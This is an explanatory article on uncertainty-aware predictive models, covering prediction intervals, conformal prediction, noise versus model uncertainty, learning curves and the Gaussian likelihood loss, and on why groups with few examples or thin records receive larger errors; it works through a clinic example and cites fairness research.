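# Why predictors that report their own uncertainty can be less accurate for groups with little data, and how this widens economic gaps

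## Predictions that come with a measure of uncertainty

A predictive model uses recorded information about a case (its features) to estimate something not yet known (the outcome). Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate who will need a bed. Many models return only one number. An uncertainty-aware predictor also returns a measure of how far that number may be wrong, which can be a variance, a range of values or a list of possible answers.

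Suppose a clinic wants to predict how many visits each patient will make next year, so that it can hire enough nurses and call in the people likely to need help. It trains a model on several years of records, using each patient's age, diagnoses and past visits as features and the following year's visits as the outcome. The model predicts 6 visits for a 61-year-old man with diabetes and 6 for a 34-year-old woman who registered last spring. From these predictions alone, the clinic would plan for both patients in the same way. If the model also returns a range, 4 to 8 visits for him and 0 to 15 for her, the clinic can book his appointments in advance. Her 6 is hardly more than a guess, so a nurse might phone her, or the clinic might decide not to use the number. Withholding a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold is called abstention.

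The range is a prediction interval, which *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes as a lower and an upper bound between which the outcome lies with high probability. The clinic chooses that probability. If it chooses 90%, about nine in ten intervals should contain the true number of visits. When the outcome is a label, such as the department a patient will need, the predictor gives a prediction set instead, which is a list of possible labels such as "cardiology or kidney care".

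### Noise and doubt about the model

The woman's interval could be wide because her year is hard to predict. Two patients with identical records can have very different years, since one slips on the ice and the other doesn't, and the clinic can't predict which from any number of past patients. Variation that the recorded features can't explain, however many examples there are, is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty (uncertainty due to chance). But the interval could also be wide because the clinic has seen very few newly registered women in their thirties. Their typical number of visits might be 3 or 9, and a few hundred more such patients would be enough to tell. This doubt about the right model, which more examples would reduce, is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

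*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives two examples of uncertainty. Nobody can say how a tossed coin will land. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

Data are heteroscedastic when the amount of noise differs from person to person. Healthy 25-year-olds at the clinic might nearly all make between 0 and 2 visits, while people with heart failure make anywhere from 3 to 30. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024), a benchmark for uncertainty estimates in fairness research, gives the example of two students with the same average test score. One has a stable home and earns nearly the same mark every time, while the other's marks vary with circumstances at home. A model that predicts only the average gives the same prediction for both.

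Whether uncertainty counts as noise or as model uncertainty depends on which features the records include. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly on two, so the apparent noise came from a missing feature. In a clinic, the missing feature might be whether the patient also sees a specialist elsewhere. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that reliability engineers have known for some time that variation that is irreducible in a simple model can have structure in a richer one. But a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more examples, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect added features to lower noise and raise model uncertainty, which could be a poor trade for a small group of patients.

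Some uncertainty fits neither description well. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that a predictor can face uncertainty that is not noise, that no amount of data from the usual source reduces, and that a single observation of another kind removes. A loose example is the patients who vanish from the clinic's records, some because they recovered and others because they went to another hospital. Ten more years of the clinic's own records might not separate the two groups, while one look at an insurer's files would. So whether more data would help depends on which data the clinic can get.

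### How models produce the measure

The most direct way to get a measure of uncertainty is to have the model output two numbers for each patient, an expected number of visits and a variance around it. Training penalises the model when the actual outcome was improbable under that output. A small variance brings a low penalty when the prediction is close and a heavy one when it misses, so the model learns to give small variances to patients like the 25-year-olds and large ones to people with heart failure. For a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted probability p is enough. Rosenblatt and Witter take the standard deviation to be the square root of p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a patient with an even chance of coming back and 0.3 for a patient with a 90% chance.

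Quantile regression estimates the edges of the interval instead of the average. For a 90% interval, the clinic fits one model to predict the number of visits that only 5% of similar patients fall below, and another to predict the number that only 5% exceed. Training penalizes guesses that are too low and too high unequally. For the upper edge, each visit by which the model guesses too low adds 0.95 to the penalty and each visit too high adds 0.05, so the prediction rises until about one patient in twenty lies above it. The interval can be narrow for one patient and wide for another, which suits heteroscedastic data. But with a limited number of examples, the method does not guarantee that the intervals will contain the truth 90% of the time. In experiments by Romano and colleagues, intervals that neural networks produced with this method sometimes contained the truth much less often than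 they should have.

Another approach measures uncertainty by how much models disagree. An ensemble is a collection of models, often each fitted to a different random resample of the past patients. Suppose five models predict 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 visits for one patient, and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 for another. Both sets average 6, but the second prediction depends much more on which past patients the clinic happened to have. Bayesian models apply a similar principle to every candidate model, weighting each one by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data, then averaging the predictions by weight.

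Averaging the candidates hides model uncertainty, which appears in the spread between them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, and the averaged probability of heads is one half for both. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, examine the spread with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a distribution instead of a fixed number. They draw many sets of weights and make a prediction with each. They measure model uncertainty as the variance between the draws and noise as the average variance within a draw.

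Conformal prediction can be added to any of these methods. The clinic sets aside some past patients, runs the finished model on them and records its errors. If nine in ten of those predictions were within 4 visits of the true number, every new prediction gets a margin of 4 visits on either side. With a small correction, this guarantees the chosen coverage on average over all patients. In the basic version, every patient's interval has the same width. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) addresses this limitation by using quantile regression as the underlying model, following Romano and colleagues. Group-wise calibration runs the procedure separately on each group's held-out cases.

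### Four things that "accuracy" can mean

When someone asks whether a model is accurate for a group of patients, they could mean any of four quantities. Prediction error is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. Stated uncertainty is the model's own estimate of how large that error is likely to be. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true outcome. Average (or marginal) coverage counts all patients together, and group (or group-conditional) coverage counts only the patients in one group. Interval width is the distance between an interval's two bounds. Width matters because a model can achieve high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful, such as 0 to 60 visits.

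In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that a good deal of confusion in machine learning comes from conflating different quantities related to uncertainty. On their account, a model's stated uncertainty is the loss one would expect if its probabilities were right, which is not guaranteed. For squared error, this expected loss is the variance of the predicted distribution.

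An example with invented numbers shows how far the quantities can differ. Suppose the clinic checks twenty predictions, ten for patients who registered years ago and ten for new patients. For the long-registered patients, the predictions were off by 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 visits. For the new patients, they were off by 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 7. The clinic then tries two sets of intervals, one with the same margin for everybody and one with a separate margin for each group.

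| | Long-registered patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in visits | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Average error according to the model | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Margin of 4 for everyone: coverage | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Margin of 4 for everyone: width | 8 | 8 |
| Margins of 2 and 6: coverage | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Margins of 2 and 6: width | 4 | 12 |

Average coverage is 18 out of 20, or 90%, with either set of intervals, so it doesn't show that the single margin covers only 80% of the new patients. Separate margins correct this shortfall but make the new patients' intervals three times as wide as the others'. Neither choice changes the predictions, so the new patients' average error is 3.0 either way.

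The model's figure of 1.5 for the new patients is half the real error, which is a separate failure from its poor predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter call uncertainty estimates calibrated when the stated variance matches the variance of the actual outcomes. One of their checks groups cases with similar stated uncertainty and measures how widely the real errors spread. A figure of 3.0 would have passed such a check even though the predictions were just as poor. Kuzucu and colleagues make the same point about fairness between groups. They built artificial datasets on which a classifier was fair by the usual measures of its predictions but had unequal uncertainty, and another on which its uncertainty was equal but its predictions were unfair.

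In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) ran an exercise very close to the clinic one on real data. They used 139 features to predict a score for each person's use of medical services, on a logarithmic scale, for 15,656 people from a 2016 US survey of medical expenditure. A single conformal margin gave everyone an interval 2.907 wide. Coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people, against a target of 90%. When they calibrated each group separately, still using one shared model, coverage was 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people, with intervals 2.738 and 3.150 wide respectively. White people were harder to predict here. They were also the smaller group, with 6,016 people against 9,640, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was the reason. The paper lists several possible causes of such a gap, including too little data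 on a group and features that are less informative about it.

### Few examples and thin records

A group can have little data because few of its members are in the dataset, or because the dataset contains little about each of them. *Big Data in Context* (Lee and Viswanath, 2020) distinguishes these problems in health research, using "data absenteeism" for the absence of underprivileged people from databases and treating messy and incomplete data about the people who are present as a separate problem. Absence is fairly easy to count. The paper cites a study of 51 US biobanks in which Hispanic and Latino people made up 7% of those enrolled, compared with 18% of the population in the census.

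Incomplete records are harder to notice than missing people, because the people still appear in the data. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, linked the health records of more than 8,000 adults in a Florida network to their claims with Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. On average, the records captured about 20% of the care in the claims. Where they captured less than 10%, the records alone understated a standard illness score by 2.24 points, compared with 0.34 points where they captured at least 80%. Although Hispanic patients made up about a quarter of the sample, only 17% of them had records that met the study's threshold of 30% captured, compared with 25% of white patients and 28% of Black patients. Ethnicity alone doesn't explain this pattern, because among privately insured patients in Louisiana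 the Hispanic group had the largest share above the threshold.

Some groups have thinner medical records partly because of how they get care. According to *Bias in medical AI*, patients of low socioeconomic status receive fewer diagnostic tests and are more likely to attend several institutions, which may keep their records in different systems. Data can also be thin in a single field, such as family history. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the availability and detail of family history differed by sex, race and ethnicity, and preferred language. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined a model of colorectal cancer risk in which the quality of reported family history varied by race. Adding race as a feature improved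 the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group.

The two kinds of data poverty produce different kinds of uncertainty. Having few examples from a group mainly leaves model uncertainty, which shrinks as more of its members join the data. Thin records mainly add noise, because variation that the missing fields would have explained now looks like chance, and adding more equally thin records won't change that. The clinic can get some idea of which problem it has by plotting a learning curve, which shows the model's error against the number of training examples. If a group's curve is still falling, more patients from that group should help. If it has flattened at a high level, the records may be too thin, or these patients' visits may just be harder to predict, and the clinic can't tell which from the curve.

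Data-poor groups and socially disadvantaged groups often overlap, but they are not the same. The medical survey, for example, included more non-white than white people. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies a case in which better-off people have less complete records. US government agencies routinely hold the medical claims of people on public insurance but not those of the privately insured, so a field for doctor visits in the past year can show 0 for a privately insured person who went seven times. More complete records can also disadvantage the people in them. Akpinar and colleagues quote the critic Eubanks on a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment, which in her view unfairly singles out low-income families because its data cover only families who use public services.

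## Why a group with few examples gets larger errors

The clinic's model missed by 3.0 visits on average for new patients and by 1.2 for long-registered ones. New patients' visits may be harder to predict from their records (noise), the model's form may not suit them (bias), or the clinic may have seen too few of them (variance). Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proved that a group's error is the sum of these three parts. Only variance reliably shrinks as the group contributes more examples.

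### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the clinic could draw many samples of past patients, all the same size and from the same population, and train the same model on each. For one new patient, the models would give different predictions, perhaps 4, 6 and 8 visits. Variance is the average squared distance between these predictions and their mean. The best possible prediction from her record is the true average number of visits among people with records like hers. Bias is the squared distance between that best prediction and the mean of the models' predictions. Noise is the spread of actual visits around the best prediction.

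In an invented example, people with her record make 5 visits on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the retrained models predict 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Her expected squared error is 14, made up of 9 for noise, 1 for bias and 4 for variance. Ten times as many patients might cut the variance to 0.4 and the error to 10.4. With this model and these features, adding more patients would never bring the error below 10.

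In Theorem 1, Chen and colleagues average these terms over everyone in a group. The gap in error between two groups is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, which can cancel. A group with few examples and steady habits can have the same error as a large group whose members behave erratically, so equal errors don't show that both groups have enough data. When the outcome is yes or no and each prediction counts as right or wrong, the terms need weights. Variance can even lower the error, because when most of the retrained models give the wrong answer, a model that disagrees with them gives the right one.

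Bias can remain however many examples a group has. A model that fits a straight line to visits by age, for instance, will be wrong for any group whose visits rise and then fall. More examples help indirectly, by making it safe to fit a more flexible model. When several groups share a model, more examples from one group can also move the model towards that group.

If noise differs between two groups, Proposition 1 in Chen and colleagues' paper rules out equal errors unless the model gets new information or makes someone's predictions worse. Even the best possible model, with no bias or variance, has an error gap equal to the difference in noise. Suppose a clinic's predictions have noise of 9 for new patients and 4 for long-registered ones. To equalise the best model's errors without new features, the clinic would have to add 5 to the error for long-registered patients, which helps nobody.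 Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unrecorded variables, so the remedy for a group with thin records is to record more about its members.

The clinic can estimate variance from how much predictions vary across models fitted to resamples of its patients. Noise and bias are much harder to separate when there are many features, and Chen and colleagues note that estimates of noise are not guaranteed to converge without further assumptions about the data. But noise is the same for two models tested on the same people, so the clinic can measure which has more bias without knowing how much noise there is.

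### The learning curve of a group

For each group, Chen and colleagues assume that error falls with the number of training examples along a power curve:

error = α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group. The floor δ is the error that would remain with unlimited examples, made up of noise and any remaining model bias. The term α n^(−β) is the part of the error that shrinks as n grows, where α sets its size and β sets how quickly it shrinks. The formula applies above some minimum sample size, and each group has its own α, β and δ.

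Suppose new and long-registered patients have identical curves, with α = 40, β = 0.5 and δ = 4, and the clinic has 100 new patients and 10,000 long-registered ones. The squared error is 8.0 for new patients and 4.4 for long-registered ones, although neither group is harder to predict. Another 300 new patients would reduce their group's error to 6.0, while another 300 long-registered patients would reduce theirs by less than 0.01. Now suppose instead that the clinic has 1,600 new patients and their floor, δ, is 7. Their error is again 8.0, but quadrupling their number would reduce it by only 0.5.

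The exponent β matters when deciding whose data to buy, because halving the removable error takes twice the examples if β is 1, four times if β is 0.5, and 32 times if β is 0.2. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a survey of the theory, gives 0.5 as the standard exponent and 1 when some model in the chosen class makes no errors. It also notes that problems with many dimensions tend to have small exponents, so doubling the sample reduces the removable error only slightly.

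Error curves with different exponents can cross more than once. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one error is 100/n² + 1 and the other is 50/n, where n is the number of examples. The second is smaller with one example, larger with ten (5 against 2), and smaller again with a hundred (0.5 against 1.01). So the ranking of two groups may change as their samples grow. The floor is also hard to estimate, because at practical sample sizes most of the error is usually the part that more data would remove. Chen and colleagues illustrated this on artificial data with known floors of 0.0003 for one group and 0.007 for the other. They trained on up to 131,072 examples, and curves extrapolated from smaller samples estimated those floors poorly.

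### When other people's data helps

The curve depends only on the number of examples from the group itself, but most models train on all groups together. To see how this affects a small group, suppose the clinic wants to estimate the average outcome in group B. Individual outcomes vary around their group's mean with variance 1, and the clinic can either use B's examples alone or pool them with group A's.

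With n_B examples of its own, B's estimate has an expected squared error of 1/n_B. The pooled estimate settles on a weighted average of the two groups' means. If the true means are a distance d apart and N is the total number of examples, the pooled estimate is off-centre for B by (n_A/N)d, and it has a variance of 1/N. Its expected squared error for B is therefore

(n_A/N)² d² + 1/N

Pooling helps B when this is less than 1/n_B, which simplifies to d² < 1/n_A + 1/n_B.

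| Expected squared error | 9,000 A and 1,000 B, means 1 apart | 9,900 A and 100 B, means 0.02 apart |
|---|---|---|
| B, pooled | 0.81 | 0.0005 |
| B, own data only | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| A, pooled | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| A, own data only | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |

When B has 1,000 examples and the two groups' means are 1 apart, pooling B's examples with A's makes B's error about 800 times larger. When B has 100 examples and the means are 0.02 apart, pooling makes B's error about 20 times smaller, because A's 9,900 examples reduce random error by more than the small difference in means adds. Pooling helps B if the means are less than 0.033 apart when B has 1,000 examples, or less than 0.10 apart when it has 100, so a group with fewer examples can differ more and still benefit.

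The quantity 1/n_A + 1/n_B is also the variance of the measured difference between the two sample means. Pooling therefore reduces error for both groups when the true difference is smaller than the standard error of the measured difference, and increases it for both when the true difference is larger. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect a difference smaller than that standard error at most about 17% of the time. The effect of pooling is much larger for B than for A. In the first case, it raises A's error by 0.01 and B's by 0.81.

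With noise included, the squared error in predicting an individual is 1.01 for group A, 1.81 for group B and 1.09 overall. A clinic that judges its model by the average would hardly notice the larger error for B, because B makes up a tenth of the data and so gets a tenth of the weight. If the model has no feature that separates the groups, no single prediction has a lower average squared error than the pooled mean.

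A predictor that reports its own uncertainty may not reveal this error either. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.01, yet it is 0.9 away from B's mean. Models refitted on resamples of the same 10,000 people would give nearly the same wrong estimate for B, because the spread between models measures variance and this error is bias. A model that estimated one variance for everyone would put it at about 1.09, but B's mean squared error is 1.81.

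A group's own estimate can be combined with information from other groups. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, consider economists who combine estimates of the same effect from several countries or sites, and derive the best compromise for a simple case in which the centre of the groups is known. The group's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + v) and the centre gets the rest, where v is the variance of the group's own estimate and τ² measures how far groups typically lie from the centre. For a group of 100 with v = 0.01, if groups typically differ from the centre by 0.1, the weight is one half, and the expected squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.005 compared with using the group's own estimate alone.

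That is an average over groups, and the error for a particular group can still increase. With half the weight on the centre, Fairall and Glinnan's condition for a group to benefit is that its squared distance from the centre is less than 3v. A group with 100 examples whose true value is 0.3 from the centre gets an error of 0.025, which is 2.5 times the error from using its own data alone. The rule gives the centre the most weight when a group has few examples, so the groups most at risk are those that are both small and far from the centre.

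### Shared and separate parts of a model

Real models have many parameters, and a small group may need its own data for only some of them. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the learning curve so that a group's error depends separately on its own number of examples and on the total across groups. In one of the paper's examples, two groups share the same slopes but have different baselines. In the clinic, age and diagnosis might affect everyone's visits in the same way, while new patients start from a higher level. All patients' data would help estimate the slopes, but only new patients' data would help estimate their baseline, which adds 1/n_B to their error relative to the noise.

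The extra parameter makes estimates less precise. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* calculates, for clinical risk models, how wide the uncertainty around each person's estimated risk will be at a given sample size. With ethnicity left out and 511 participants, the average width was 0.17 for both White and Asian participants, although the groups differed greatly in size. With ethnicity included, the recommended minimum rose to 795 participants and the widths differed markedly across ethnic groups. Rolf and colleagues likewise found that errors for groups with few examples could worsen more sharply when group membership was a feature.

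The equal widths do not imply equal accuracy. If risk differs by ethnicity after accounting for the other predictors, the model that omits ethnicity gives narrow intervals around a wrong number, as in the pooling example. Adding race improved the colorectal cancer model that Zink and colleagues examined.

The choice between one model and several also depends on how many examples each group has. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each group and got higher errors for both, since neither classifier could learn from the other group's examples. *Development and validation of cluster-specific diagnostic models for osteoporosis* compared a single diagnostic model for kidney patients with separate models for clinical clusters. With 411 and 716 patients in two clusters, the separate models distinguished cases from non-cases slightly less well than the single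 model. In a cohort with 26,794 and 48,883 patients in the same clusters, the separate models did slightly better for the larger cluster but still worse for the smaller one.

Yet sharing a model can also create gaps between groups that separate models wouldn't have. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows this mathematically for a form of linear regression, even when the groups are equal in size. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) analyse one linear model that must serve two groups, as US lending law commonly requires. They find that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even if the overall loss barely changes. When the groups are alike, limited data adds error mainly through variance. When the relationship between features and outcome differs greatly between the groups, it adds error mainly through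 bias, because the shared line is a compromise between them and the clinic or lender has to estimate where that compromise should fall.

Rolf and colleagues trained models on skin-lesion photographs from several studies and found that including the largest study made predictions worse for the other studies. That study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. They scored models by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On images from the other studies, a model trained on everything scored 0.890, and a model trained without SONIC scored 0.905.

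### Three datasets

Chen and colleagues tested their decomposition on incomes, book reviews and deaths in intensive care, and the three came out quite differently.

The income data cover 32,561 people from a US census file, a third of them women. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as a feature. Among people who earned more than that, it missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men. Chen and colleagues retrained it on samples of increasing size, 50 times at each size, and the gap between these two rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. When they extrapolated the error curves to unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points remained.

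The model wrongly predicted that 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women earned more than $50,000, and the extrapolated gap in these false positives with unlimited data was still 8 points. Noise was also higher for men by every method tried. A nearest-neighbour method, based on how often similar people have different incomes, put the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Although women were the smaller group, the model made fewer mistakes about them overall, probably because only about one in ten women in the data earned more than $50,000, so guessing "under" was usually right. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features explain managers' pay better for men, in which case finer job categories would help more than data on more people.

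The book data are the clearest case of error from too few examples. Chen and colleagues predicted readers' ratings from the text of 13,244 Goodreads reviews, 82% of which were of books by men. The squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. They then held the number of reviews for male authors at 1,939 and increased the number for female authors from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for female authors fell far below the error for male authors, which suggests that collecting more reviews of books by women could remove the gap.

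Its evidence from the learning curves is weaker. The fitted floors were 0.0011 for male and 0.0013 for female authors, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that noise hardly differs. But a squared error of 0.001 means predicting a stranger's star rating to within about 0.03 of a star, which nobody can do from a review. The extrapolation must have run well past what the data could support, so the experiment at fixed size is better evidence for the conclusion.

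### Whether accuracy follows group size

In the third dataset, the largest group did not get the most accurate predictions. Chen and colleagues used clinical notes from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital would die there. About 71% of the patients were White, 9% Black, 3% Hispanic and 2% Asian, with the rest recorded as "other". Hispanic patients, with 832 people in the data, had the lowest error, and patients recorded as "other", the second-largest group, had the highest.

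Differences in death rates don't fully explain this, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different errors. Chance may explain some of it. Chen and colleagues remark that the smaller groups tended towards the extremes. Small samples also tend to give extreme results by chance, and a fifth of 832 patients includes only about 17 deaths. Still, the confidence intervals of the best- and worst-predicted groups overlapped little.

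Error fell for every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. But larger groups did not always have lower error, since each group had its own minimum error that more examples could not reduce. For patients whose notes concerned cancer, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and there was no sign in the learning curves that adding patients would help. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting laboratory results and fuller histories for these patients instead.

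In other medical models too, groups with fewer examples do not always score lower. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports an AUC of 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients, and attributes such gaps to the make-up of the database. But the AUC was higher for women (0.900) than for men (0.892), even though the database had more men. A higher score for a minority group can also be a warning sign. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model of opioid use with an AUC of 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, and traces such results to bias that entered the data before anyone built the model.

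### Changing only the group's share

Groups differ in more than sample size, so comparing their errors doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer examples. A cleaner design keeps the total number of training examples fixed and changes only how many come from each group. Rolf and colleagues did this with five datasets and found that average error was mostly flat across the middle range of group shares and rose steeply near the ends. In the skin-lesion data, it rose once patients aged 55 or over made up less than a fifth of the training set. This pattern roughly fits a power curve, in which a group's first few hundred examples reduce error the most.

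Experiments on medical images give more mixed support for the idea that groups with fewer examples get larger errors. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) trained chest X-ray models at different ratios of men to women. For collapsed lungs in one dataset, the models did better on men whatever the ratio. In a second dataset they did better on women for the same condition, so biology alone can't be the reason. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* varied the share of Black and White patients in training a model to outline the prostate on scans. Results were best for both races at equal shares. As the number of Black patients in training rose, the spread of scores for Black patients narrowed, but their median score didn't change significantly. More examples therefore seem to have reduced the large errors for this group without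 much changing the typical result, a pattern that an average score would partly hide.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested most systematically how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy. They fine-tuned models for chest X-rays, skin lesions and toxic online comments, each on eleven datasets of the same size in which a given group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The effect ranged from none to substantial. The X-ray model was equally accurate on old patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only old patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included no images from that source.

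They then found that who benefits could be predicted from how far apart the two groups lay in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a network computes from each input before making its prediction. Where people with the same diagnosis had similar representations regardless of group, one group's data could stand in for the other's. The usual explanations did not predict who benefits: a small share of the original data, poor initial accuracy, or an unusual balance of positive and negative cases.

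In a toy example, Alloula and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, with some digits in red and others in green. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many the fine-tuning included. When the groups were instead digits above and below 5, which have different shapes, accuracy dropped sharply when one group was scarce. They also proved that if the representation stays fixed and the groups' representations differ by at most ε, changing the mix of groups can't change a group's accuracy by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Training a model to keep the groups' representations closer together also made it less sensitive to the mix.

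This is the pooling condition again, but with distance measured in the representation instead of between means. However, the main experiments started with models already trained on a random sample containing both groups, and adjusted only the last layer. When Alloula and colleagues trained from scratch, the effect of a group's share was up to ten times as strong. Their results are therefore better evidence about adding data to an existing model than about a group that was missing from the start.

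*WIDER-FAIR* (2026) tested how removing one ethnic group at a time from the training images affects face detection. Detection barely changed, even for the removed group, except that leaving out Black faces made the model worse at finding them. The model already detected Black faces less often than others.

Results were different again in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, which studied people with type 1 diabetes. The ratio of Black to White participants in the training data had no detectable effect on error, and neither did the size of the general training set. Fine-tuning the model on more data did reduce error, by 0.111 for every additional 1,000 samples from a baseline of 1.890. The fine-tuning sets averaged about 4,400 samples, compared with about 514,000 in the general training sets.

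Group labels limit what all of these experiments can show. Alloula and colleagues warn that a model that is insensitive to the balance between "white" and "non-white" patients may still depend on the balance among the many groups that "non-white" combines. They also caution against using such a result as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised people.

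## Models that estimate their own noise, and ensembles of models

The clinic's learning curves are for models that predict one number. When a model also predicts its own variance, patients with a large predicted variance count for less in training. That is sensible if their visits really are noisy, but if the model just hasn't learned to predict them yet, the low weight can keep it from learning to.

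### The Gaussian likelihood loss

The model gives each patient a mean μ and a variance σ², and the penalty depends on how improbable the actual number of visits, y, is under a normal (Gaussian) distribution with those values. Leaving out a constant, it is

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term is the squared error divided by the variance, so it shrinks as the variance grows. The first term grows with the variance, which stops the model from predicting a huge variance for everyone.

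Training adjusts the model in many small steps that each lower the loss a little. How hard one patient pulls on the predicted mean is the derivative of the loss with respect to μ:

(μ − y) / σ²

With squared error as the loss, the pull would be just μ − y. Suppose the model predicts 6 visits for two patients who both made 10, and gives one a variance of 1 and the other 4. The first patient pulls the prediction up with a strength of 4, and the second with a strength of 1. So a case with variance 4 has a quarter of the weight of a case with variance 1, although the model missed both by the same amount.

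The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴), which is zero when the variance equals the squared error. If a group of patients shares one variance, it settles at their average squared error. If the group's visits vary around their true mean with variance s², and the prediction is m visits away from that mean, the shared variance settles at s² + m². The loss doesn't separate the two parts, so the model's error is included in its estimate of the noise.

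### How a poor fit stays poor

Once the variance has settled at s² + m², the group's average pull on its own prediction is m / (s² + m²). With a noise variance of 1, the pull is 0.5 when the prediction is 1 visit off, 0.3 when it is 3 off and 0.1 when it is 10 off. Under squared error, the pulls would be 1, 3 and 10. Beyond a certain point, larger errors get weaker corrections from the likelihood loss.

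*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can go badly wrong on an easy problem, fitting a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but with the likelihood loss it still missed part of the curve after 10 million. The network fitted one end first and its variance estimate shrank there, which gave those points more weight, while the estimate stayed large elsewhere. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that this had the same effect as sampling the badly fitted points about a hundred times less often than the training procedure specified.

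They name two causes. Early in training, the network's internal features are too coarse to represent the curve, so it fits something close to a straight line, with errors above and below that cancel out. The unequal weights then keep it close to that line. Learning can stop completely in the badly fitted region if the errors there are much larger than the noise elsewhere, or if well-fitted points greatly outnumber badly fitted ones. A badly fitted group with few examples meets the second condition.

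The clinic's pooling problem shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 9,000 long-registered and 1,000 new patients, with a noise variance of 1 in both groups and true means 3 visits apart. Early in training, the model might already predict different variances for the two groups but still predict the same mean. New patients would then get about 1% of the weight under the likelihood loss, even though they are 10% of the data.

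To fix this, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each case's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the modeller chooses. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by changing it. The pull on the mean becomes (μ − y) / σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the original likelihood loss, and setting it to 1 gives the same pull as squared error. At 0.5, the model divides each miss by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the case with variance 4 has half the weight of the case with variance 1. The table shows where the shared prediction would settle in the clinic's example.

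| | β = 0 (likelihood) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 (squared-error pull) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients' share of the weight | 1.1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Distance from long-registered patients' mean | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Distance from new patients' mean | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.70 |
| Variance stated for new patients (true noise: 1) | 9.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

None of the three settings gives new patients a good prediction, because the model would first have to learn that the groups differ. But a higher β makes errors on new patients count more in training, which pushes the model more strongly to learn that difference.

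The remedy mostly worked in Seitzer and colleagues' experiments. One task was to predict how an object slides when an agent acts on it. A model trained with the likelihood loss assigned high variance to a fraction of the cases and in effect ignored them, although they mattered most because they involved the physical interactions. The typical error was 0.0192 with the likelihood loss, 0.0064 with β at 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared error. The difference was much smaller when they estimated depth from photographs (0.385 against 0.379).

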